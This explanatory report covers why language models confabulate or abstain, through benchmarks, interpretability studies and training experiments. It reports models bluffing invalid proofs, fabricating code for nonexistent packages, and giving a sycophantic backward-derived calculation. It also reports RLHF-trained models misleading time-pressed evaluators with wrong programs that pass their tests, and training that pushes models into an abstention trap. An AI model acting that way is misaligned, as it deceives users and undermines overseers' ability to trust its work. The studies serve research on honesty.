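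| Model and test date | Right (% of all questions) | Wrong (% of all questions) | Abstained or partial (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, spring 2026 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
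| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, version 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 |

### Changes from one version to the next

Google's models changed the most. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro at its release, the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This means that when either model failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining to answer. Gemini 3 Pro was 14 percentage points more accurate than Grok 4, the previous leader, so Gemini 2.5 Pro can have answered no more than about 39% of the questions correctly. It therefore gave wrong answers to at least 54% of them, compared with 41% for Gemini 3 Pro. The number of wrong answers fell by about a quarter or more because the newer model got more questions right.

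The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, broke the pattern. It was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, but its hallucination rate was lower, at 50%. The drop can't have come from learning more facts, because the model got no more questions right. By late 2026, the rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

xAI's models improved as well. Grok 4 had a rate of 64% in November 2025. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that its successor gave a wrong answer to only 22% of the questions it missed, which was then a record. Grok 4.20 scored 48 on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, compared with 57 for the leaders, so the most capable models weren't the ones most likely to abstain.

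The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models rose from about 51% for GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to 86% for GPT-5.5, then fell with GPT-6 Astra. The September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gives Astra an index of 44 and lists no accuracy above 65% for it. Allowing for rounding, Astra therefore got at most 22% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of at most 64%.

Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model in a different series. But Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was about twice as high, so it gave slightly more wrong answers in total.

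These results show that a developer can change how often a model abstains without much change in its accuracy. They don't support a general claim that newer models bluff more or less. Any comparison of the rates needs caution because each model misses a different set of questions. A more accurate model misses fewer questions, and those are probably more obscure, which may make it easier or harder for the model to recognise that it can't answer them.

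A low rate also isn't enough to make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon didn't reach the top three on the index, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right.

The choice between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon depends on the error penalty. On version 1.1, Fable gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions and about 17 more wrong ones, so Carbon scores higher for any penalty above roughly 0.5. In the earlier example, Fable would be better for the user who checks everything, with a penalty of 0.2, and Carbon would be much better for the user who checks nothing, with a penalty of 9.

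### Why a fixed test gets easier

A fixed set of questions can give the impression that a model has learned to admit failure when it has only learned the answers. Suppose that two versions of a model both answer wrongly on 90% of the questions they miss and abstain on the other 10%:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, old test | 40 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
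| New version, old test | 80 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| New version, harder test | 40 | 54 | 6 | 90% |

The new version of the model gives two thirds fewer wrong answers on the old test, but wrong answers return to their former level once the test includes enough questions beyond the model's ability. Users may likewise see as many wrong answers as before if they give a better model harder work.

Test makers now have to replace questions often. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy for models, and most models' scores dropped slightly even though the models hadn't changed. It also cut CritPt, a test of research-level physics, from 70 questions to 40, removing the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts.

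Scores on mathematics tests rose even faster. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, according to the news outlet QbitAI. Several other mathematics tests that were hard in 2025 were also nearly solved by then. Failures on the 2025 problems are therefore weak evidence of what current models can solve. It is also hard to learn from a near-perfect score what a model does when it fails, because there are almost no failures to examine.

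### Questions that have no answer

Unanswerable questions avoid part of this problem, because a more capable model can't learn the missing answer. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets. Some questions lacked necessary information, some rested on a false premise, and some were about things nobody knows.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that this training concentrates on. A carefully written instruction increased abstention but didn't solve the problem. The result is plausible because most reasoning training rewards a model for reaching an answer. However, the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and the later Gemini results show that the tendency can change.

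Models of similar size can also differ greatly in how often they confabulate. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, asked four small models 110 questions with false premises, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. They counted a response as a confabulation if the model gave a substantive answer and stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. The model that Apple supplies to app developers confabulated on 69% of the questions, and the other three did so on 26%, 13% and 7%.

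Apple's model declined only 0.7% of the 150 answerable control questions, so it was declining very little overall rather than avoiding false refusals at the edge of what it knew. Its wrong answers were also hard to tell from its right ones. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 visible features, including length, hedging and stated confidence, and it ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All four models have only about three or four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading assistants.

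### Proofs

A proof must be right at every step, so checking one takes an expert much longer than comparing a date with an answer key. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest. Experienced competitors graded each full written proof out of seven, as the olympiad does.

Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. The models consistently presented their attempts as solutions, so almost every claim of success from the models below 5% was false. Human contestants also fail most olympiad problems, but Petrov and colleagues note that contestants usually know when they haven't found a proof.

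The study also tested language models as graders, and they inflated the scores by up to a factor of 20. A developer who used such a grader in training would reward convincing but invalid proofs. Asking another assistant to check a proof is also a poor substitute for asking a mathematician, at least with the models of early 2025.

Some of the same researchers then tested models on false statements, which cannot be proved. For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev had a language model turn problems from 2025 competitions into false statements. After an expert reviewed the changes, 504 problems remained. A model passed if it identified the statement as false, and failed if it accepted the statement and "proved" it. A language model graded the answers.

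GPT-5 had the lowest failure rate, 29%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 failed on about 70% of problems. Models failed more often when they couldn't solve the original problem. Petrov and colleagues call the failure sycophancy because the prompt presents the false statement as true. But the link with difficulty suggests that lack of ability also plays a part, since a model that can't solve a problem is less likely to detect that it has been altered. Both causes produce a confident false proof, so the test can't separate them.

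In *First Proof*, published in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions from their own unpublished research. They had already proved the answers but kept the proofs encrypted for about a week, so no model could have found them in its training text or on the web. Companies and members of the public posted proofs, and mathematicians who knew the fields examined them without a common grading scheme.

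OpenAI released attempts at all ten problems and at first said that six had a high chance of being correct. After the official solutions and outside comments appeared, it withdrew that claim for one of the six. OpenAI had consulted experts before making the claim, so people as well as the model wrongly claimed success. People also gave the model some guidance, so the exercise doesn't give a clean error rate for the model alone.

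Tony Feng and colleagues (2026) report that Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent that generates proofs and then checks them, offered solutions to six of ten research mathematics problems. For the other four, it either stated that it had found no solution or ran out of time, so the mathematicians checking its work had six proofs to read instead of ten. Most of the experts consulted accepted all six, although they disagreed about one. Ten problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the result shows that a system can attempt research mathematics and still withhold its failed attempts.

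### Impossible programming requests

A failed test doesn't show whether the model made an ordinary mistake or invented something. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) separated the two in *Refusing the Impossible* by requesting programs that nobody could write. Their test has 270 such requests in six programming languages. One is for a program that counts the exact number of distinct items in a stream of any length using a fixed amount of memory, which is mathematically impossible. Others require a software package that doesn't exist.

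The test also has 91 solvable requests, made by changing the impossible ones as little as possible. These show whether a model is recognising impossible tasks or just refusing everything. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses using a note on why each request was impossible. On a sample of 138 responses, its verdicts agreed with human labels 94% of the time.

The 17 models wrote code with no real basis for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the remaining 15%, they gave sound answers without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. The models wrongly refused solvable requests once in 1,547 times, so they could have refused considerably more often before they started turning away reasonable work.

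Dasu and colleagues classed 66% of the hallucinations as confident fabrications, which present the code as correct without caveat. Since 54% of impossible requests led to hallucinations, a little over a third of these requests ended in a confident fabrication. The 66% is less certain than the 54%, because the judge and the human labels agreed on the type of hallucination only 67% of the time.

In another 19% of the hallucinations, the output included a warning that the task might be impossible or the package might not exist, followed by the code anyway. These aren't confabulations, because the user gets a warning. They made up 29% of hallucinations in the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, compared with 4% in the two oldest models. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to detect a problem and only later learn to act on it.

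Larger models did better, but mainly on mathematical impossibilities:

| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities (% hallucinated) | Plausible but nonexistent software (% hallucinated) | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages (% hallucinated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32 | 61 | 85 |

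(The packages in the last column are part of the nonexistent software in the column before it.)

The difference is consistent with the theory of arbitrary facts. A model can learn a theorem that rules out a whole class of programs, but no rule determines whether somebody has published a package under a particular name. When asked to use a nonexistent JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an installation command, examples and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on the same request.

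Newer versions didn't always hallucinate less. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (2024) hallucinated on 37% of the impossible requests, Qwen3-Coder 30B (2025) on 56%, and the larger Qwen3-Coder-Next (2026) on 27%. The rate fell from 51% to 23% between two MiniMax versions from 2026, but the newer model was also almost twice as large and ran with different settings. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a model's age.

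MiniMax-M3's rate was lower, but it never answered 28 of the 361 requests, eight of them solvable, because it used up its output limit on reasoning. With a limit eight times as high, it finished 23 of the 28. Reasoning didn't guarantee better judgment in other models either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, far more than the similarly sized Qwen2.5-Coder.

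The wording of a request also affected the result. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests presented as examples for internal documentation and about 44% of those presented as a quick question or a learner's question. They caught 86% of misspelled package names but fabricated code for 94% of the correctly spelled JavaScript packages that didn't exist. A developer who mentions a plausible but nonexistent package during routine work is therefore less likely to get a warning than one who makes an obvious mistake.

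About 47% of the hallucinations would cause an error when the developer tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. An attacker can prevent the install error by registering an invented package name and waiting for people to install it. In another 43%, the code would compile and run, and the only fault would be a false claim about what it does, which ordinary tests might never expose.

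Every request in the part of the test that produced the 54% figure was impossible, so the figure isn't an error rate for everyday programming. Dasu and colleagues tested only models with openly available weights, so their figures don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had one attempt to respond, whereas a coding agent can look up a package name in the registry before using it. Such a lookup would catch many of the invented packages, but not the 18% of hallucinations about nonexistent software in which the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it.

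## Internal mechanisms of answering and declining

When a model writes code that uses a nonexistent package, it may have no internal signal that the package is unknown, or it may have one that doesn't change the output. To tell these cases apart, researchers trace how the model computes its answer, or ask it separately for each fact the answer depends on.

### Familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, produced individual answers. Like other large language models, it passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. A single neuron in an MLP usually has several unrelated functions, so the researchers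 trained a more readable replacement for the MLPs with 30 million "features". Many of these correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers then mapped which features influenced one another on a given prompt.

The map describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered Sacramento. This is causal evidence that the model identifies the state as a step toward naming the capital.

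A blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a "default refusal" circuit that affects how the model answers questions about people. The circuit treats a name as unfamiliar unless features for known entities inhibit it. The name Michael Jordan activates those features, so the model answers. An unknown name doesn't activate them, so the model declines.

The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, is well enough known to switch off the refusal. When asked to name one of his papers, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. The same failure might explain why so many models wrote code for dotenv-vault-lite, since its name resembles a real package's, but this is a conjecture.

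Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model's written working could differ from its computation. One hard problem was to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the model had no means of calculating the cosine. The user said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 to get 4, and confirmed the user's answer. These steps would have looked like an ordinary calculation to the user, but the model had got 0.8 by working backward from the user's answer.

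The interventions support causal claims about the prompts studied, but they can't show how often the same mechanism operates on other prompts. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples are successes, which Lindsey and colleagues call "existence proofs". Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, so the mechanism isn't unique to small research models, but it may work differently in the much more capable models released since.

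### Locating the commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically, using ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions, some answerable and some not, from each of three sets. Some of the unanswerable questions concern open problems or future events. Others can't be answered from the supplied passage, or depend on a document that the set's creators removed.

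Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient", and defined

margin = highest score among all other tokens − highest score among the 17

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. Its sign matched what the models went on to write 97.6% of the time.

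On average, the margin was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one 81% of the time, so the models had some information about which questions they could answer. Even so, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues call these cases false commitments.

Each attention head and MLP adds to the margin or subtracts from it. To find the ones that matter, the researchers gave each promising component a gate, which multiplies its output by a number between 0 and 1. They then set the gates in three steps:

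1. Adjust all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, add pressure to open every gate. A component whose gate stays shut gets the label "abstention-promoting".
3. Starting again from the settings in step 1, add pressure to close every gate. A component whose gate stays open gets the label "commitment-promoting".

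They repeated this from ten random starting points and kept the components that received the same label at least eight times. In the median model, these made up 5.2% of all components. In the first 70% of the layers, there were on average 2.5 commitment-promoting components for every abstention-promoting one, but the numbers were nearly even by the end. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that support for answering builds up first and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

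A component can get the abstention label even if it pushes toward answering, as one in the paper's appendix does on both answerable and unanswerable questions. In step 2, a gate stays shut if the component pushes toward answering more strongly on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

Removing components only partly supported their labels. Without the abstention-promoting components, 17% of all held-out cases switched from abstaining to answering and 8% switched the other way, as the label suggests. But removing the commitment-promoting components also mostly led to more answers, with 32% of cases switching to answering and only 3% to abstaining. This second removal also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The commitment-promoting components therefore seem to carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer, and the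 two groups don't simply push the model in opposite directions.

### Amplifying the abstention components

The researchers then multiplied the output of the components that promote abstention. The table shows the rate of false commitment, with averages for the two groups of models calculated from the paper's per-model figures.

| Amplification | All ten models (%) | Two Gemma models (%) | Other eight models (%) |
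|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 36 | 28 |
| 3× | 20 | 33 | 16 |
| 10× | 26 | 29 | 26 |
| 100× | 27 | 22 | 28 |
| 1,000× | 26 | 21 | 28 |

Tripling the output cut false commitment, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered, from 29.6% to 19.7%. It also raised false abstention, the share of answerable questions that they declined, from 32.0% to 41.5%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the share of wrong decisions hardly changed, from 30.8% to 30.6%. Amplification made the models decline more often without making them better at choosing which questions to decline. That could still help a user for whom a wrong answer is worse than a missing one.

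At amplifications of 100× or more, seven of the eight models outside the Gemma family lost nearly all of the improvement. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to normalisation. Each component adds its output to a running total, which the model rescales to a standard size before the next layer uses it. At 3×, the total still contains most of what the model has computed about the question. At 100× or 1,000×, the amplified output makes up nearly all of the total, and the rescaling cancels the amplification. In both cases, the next layer receives little more than the pattern from the amplified component.

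This explains why the rate levels off, but not why it levels off so much lower in the Gemma models. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the components that promote abstention can't guarantee it by themselves. In contrast, extreme amplification of the components that promote commitment almost eliminated false abstention in most models. But a model that has lost most of its information about the question isn't working normally, so the results up to 3× are better evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

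A small classifier using the circuit's activity improved decisions more than amplification did. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut false abstention from 32% to 13%. These figures imply that false commitment fell only from about 30% to 25%, so most of the improvement came from declining fewer answerable questions.

Some false commitments aren't confabulations. In one of the paper's two case studies, a passage about a Scottish election said that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to parliament. The question asked whose key figures had returned. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's "did not return", which agrees with the passage, but the study counted the reply as a failure to abstain.

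The amplification and removal experiments provide causal evidence about these ten models. Nguyen and colleagues also located the circuit in models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, where the classifier improved decisions by 6.3 percentage points on new question sets. This makes it more plausible that larger models have a similar circuit, but the study didn't test a frontier model. It also didn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a failed proof of a true theorem. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it commits to an answer, so its first token may indicate little about whether it will abstain.

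The circuit may also differ from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining is the default and familiarity suppresses it. In the open models, support for answering comes first. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different models and mostly different kinds of question.

### Errors when the model has the facts

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has all the facts it needs. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model must choose between Edward Witten, the right answer, and Albert Einstein.

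The researchers asked in separate conversations whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. A model that answers both questions correctly but chooses Einstein probably isn't missing either fact. The table compares low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. For DeepSeek, it compares the version without reasoning to the version with reasoning.

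| Model | Both facts right, low effort (% of questions) | Both facts right, high effort (% of questions) | Errors when both facts were right, low effort (%) | Errors when both facts were right, high effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76 | 86 | 18.99 | 2.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60 | 79 | 34.46 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86 | 87 | 7.91 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97 | 98 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

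Across all the questions, Claude's error rate fell from 23.9% at low effort to 6.2% at high effort. The same trained model runs at both settings, so most of the low-effort errors probably didn't come from facts missing from the model. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, Claude made 5 errors at low effort instead of 699. It could compare the scientists when given the facts, but often failed to recall and apply them from the names alone.

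The separate questions have yes-or-no answers, so Claude could have gotten some right by guessing, which complicates these results. At high effort, it got exactly one of the two wrong on 386 questions. If those errors were guesses, about as many other guesses should have been right. That would put several hundred lucky guesses among the 2,523 questions on which Claude seemed to know both facts. It chose wrongly on only 66 of those questions (2.62%), so lucky guesses could explain all of these errors.

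At low effort, the same reasoning gives about 667 lucky guesses. Claude chose the wrong scientist in 40% of the cases where it had missed one fact. At that rate, lucky guesses would account for about 270 of the 424 errors in the group that seemed to know both facts. That leaves more than 150 errors unexplained, so the evidence that some errors aren't caused by gaps in knowledge is much stronger at low effort.

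Hu and colleagues suggest that an association common in the training text can outweigh a decisive detail in the prompt. In their example, someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to get there too. On 500 everyday questions of this type, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong action 16% of the time and GPT-5.2 9%. The models didn't have to recall an obscure fact, because the prompt contained the decisive detail.

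This explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers couldn't inspect the training text or the models' internal computation. A simple preference for famous names doesn't fit the results, since at low effort Claude made errors on 17% of the questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one and on 34% of the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and a particular prize or university.

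The experiment shows that supplying the profiles caused the error rate to fall. It tested commercial models, so there is no need to extrapolate from small open ones, although newer versions of the commercial models have since appeared. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the other models' because Gemini helped write the questions. The prompt told the models to choose one of two names, so the study can't show whether they would otherwise have abstained.

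### Self-reported confidence

Hu and colleagues also compared the models' average stated confidence in right and wrong choices between scientists:

| Model and effort | Confidence when right (%) | Confidence when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 72 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 88 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 91 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 99 | 93 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 85 | 85 |

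Most of the models were somewhat less confident when they were wrong, but still highly confident. Confidence scores also aren't comparable across models. GPT-5.2 was more confident in its wrong answers than Claude was in its right ones at low effort. A user would have to learn what 80% confidence means for each model and setting, and for DeepSeek without reasoning the score was no help.

Checking answers against documents worked much better than measuring semantic entropy. In a separate test on a small Llama model's answers, semantic entropy ranked right answers above wrong ones only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A checker that had both scientists' full profiles did so 99% of the time.

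### How one wrong answer leads to others

The order in which a model writes its answer and its reasons can also cause errors. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 isn't prime, then supported this with the claim that 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is 9,685.) In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 isn't a factor of 9,677.

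The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can't test whether a large number is prime, or search a network of flights, in the computation for a single token, so it often has to guess the first word of its answer. That word stays in the text, and the most natural continuation is an explanation that agrees with it.

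GPT-4 answered 17% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 40%. When the researchers presented the false claims from the models' explanations in new sessions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. This suggests the models could often have avoided the false claims if they hadn't already committed to an answer. However, every claim tested was false, so a model that tended to say "no" would have scored well without recognising the errors.

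Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions provides better evidence that committing to an answer early causes errors, because it made the models reason before answering. They then got all the senator questions right, and got at most 10% of the prime-number questions and at most 30% of the flight questions wrong. The instruction also gave the models more tokens in which to work out the answer, so the improvement can't be attributed solely to avoiding early commitment.

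Reasoning models now routinely write their working first, so these 2023 error rates are a poor guide to current models. But a mistake in the working can still lead to others. In one of the step-by-step answers, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had only two, then made up the third. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing as the strengthening of associations, with each wrong statement already in the text making the false answer more likely. If so, a user who doubts an answer may be able to check it more reliably by asking about one claim in a new conversation, which doesn't contain the earlier mistake.

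## Training experiments that raise or lower confident error

Looking inside a finished model can show which components push it toward an answer, but not which part of its training is responsible. To find that out, researchers train the same model with different rewards and compare the results. Most of these experiments use small open models, which outsiders can retrain.

### Ratings from people with little time

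In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then trains the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effects of this training when people can't easily check the answers.

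In the reading comprehension task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the other task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs for algorithm problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

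For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and one on judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this reward imitated a hurried human check.

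| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

(The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and the code was harder to read. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't making less effort.

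An example shows why this can happen. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and evaluators accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 60%. To reach 70%, the model could get three quarters of its answers right, or it could keep the same accuracy and write wrong answers that evaluators accept 60% of the time. Both changes earn the same reward, but only the first would raise approval if evaluators caught every wrong answer. The model gains less approval by being right when answers are harder to check. Tasks that are harder to solve also leave it with more wrong answers to make convincing.

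Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the ratings, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading answers.

### The dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. The training program cut each story off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model's input did not include the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

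They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (guessing would get 50%). When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result.

A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many companies also truncate text in training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

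The reply is reasonable about raters but less convincing about the model. A model that can't see the relevant part of a story can earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively, and a developer would normally fix that. The reading results show that ratings can reward more persuasive arguments when neither the model nor the reward model has access to the truth, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

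In their critique, Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human judgments, so people might still have accepted more wrong answers after the corrected training. They don't dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The programming result is more convincing, although the training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect. But the result comes from ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rate was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

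*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence from two small Llama models. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. Unverified claims, weasel words, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) also became more common. Because paltering relies on true statements, only part of the increase in these behaviors could be confabulation.

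### Rewards for correct final answers

When a program grades answers by comparing them with a key, a persuasive argument can't raise the score of a wrong answer. But the program usually gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so it rewards guessing. Song, Shi and Zhao (*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, 2025) measured the effect by training four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems.

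All four models became less likely to decline unanswerable questions after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and only 8% afterward. AbstentionBench also found a drop in reasoning models, and here the researchers could compare the same model before and after training.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by deleting a necessary fact, making it vague or adding a contradiction. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the reader must identify it from the average of the rest. The altered version leaves out that the list starts at 1. After ordinary training, a model assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. After training that included unanswerable problems, it answered "I don't know", the only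 response rewarded on such problems.

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined, ordinary training → with 10% unanswerable (%) | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | AMC 2023 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 70 → 70 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 72 → 72 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 70 → 70 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 43 → 40 | 15 → 12 |

The smallest model barely learned to decline these problems but lost the most accuracy on AMC 2023, a contest with only 40 questions. The losses there may therefore be partly noise, or an effect of training on fewer solvable problems. Accuracy fell more clearly when a larger share of the training problems were unanswerable. When that share was 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems was about 45%, compared with 55% when there were none.

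The effect of the mixed training also carried over to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of them, up from 9%. But all five answerable test sets were in mathematics or physics, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would decline ordinary factual questions that it could answer.

More importantly for hard tasks, this reward still gives zero for "I don't know" when a problem has a solution that the model can't find. Song and colleagues taught models to notice when a problem lacks information, which is different from noticing that they have failed to solve it.

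### Rewards for abstaining

A developer can address that gap by penalizing errors in the reward. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) train models this way and suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and 99%. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), this method trains a separate model for each penalty, which is awkward for an assistant whose users have different needs.

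*TruthRL* (2025) used a penalty of 1. A right-or-wrong reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the reward with the penalty preserved it.

The training can also leave a model answering too often or abstaining too often. These experiments commonly use GRPO, which samples several responses to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model starts out right 20% of the time on some type of question, and a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. Answering then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training favours abstaining. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if more practice would have enabled it to find the answer. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap".

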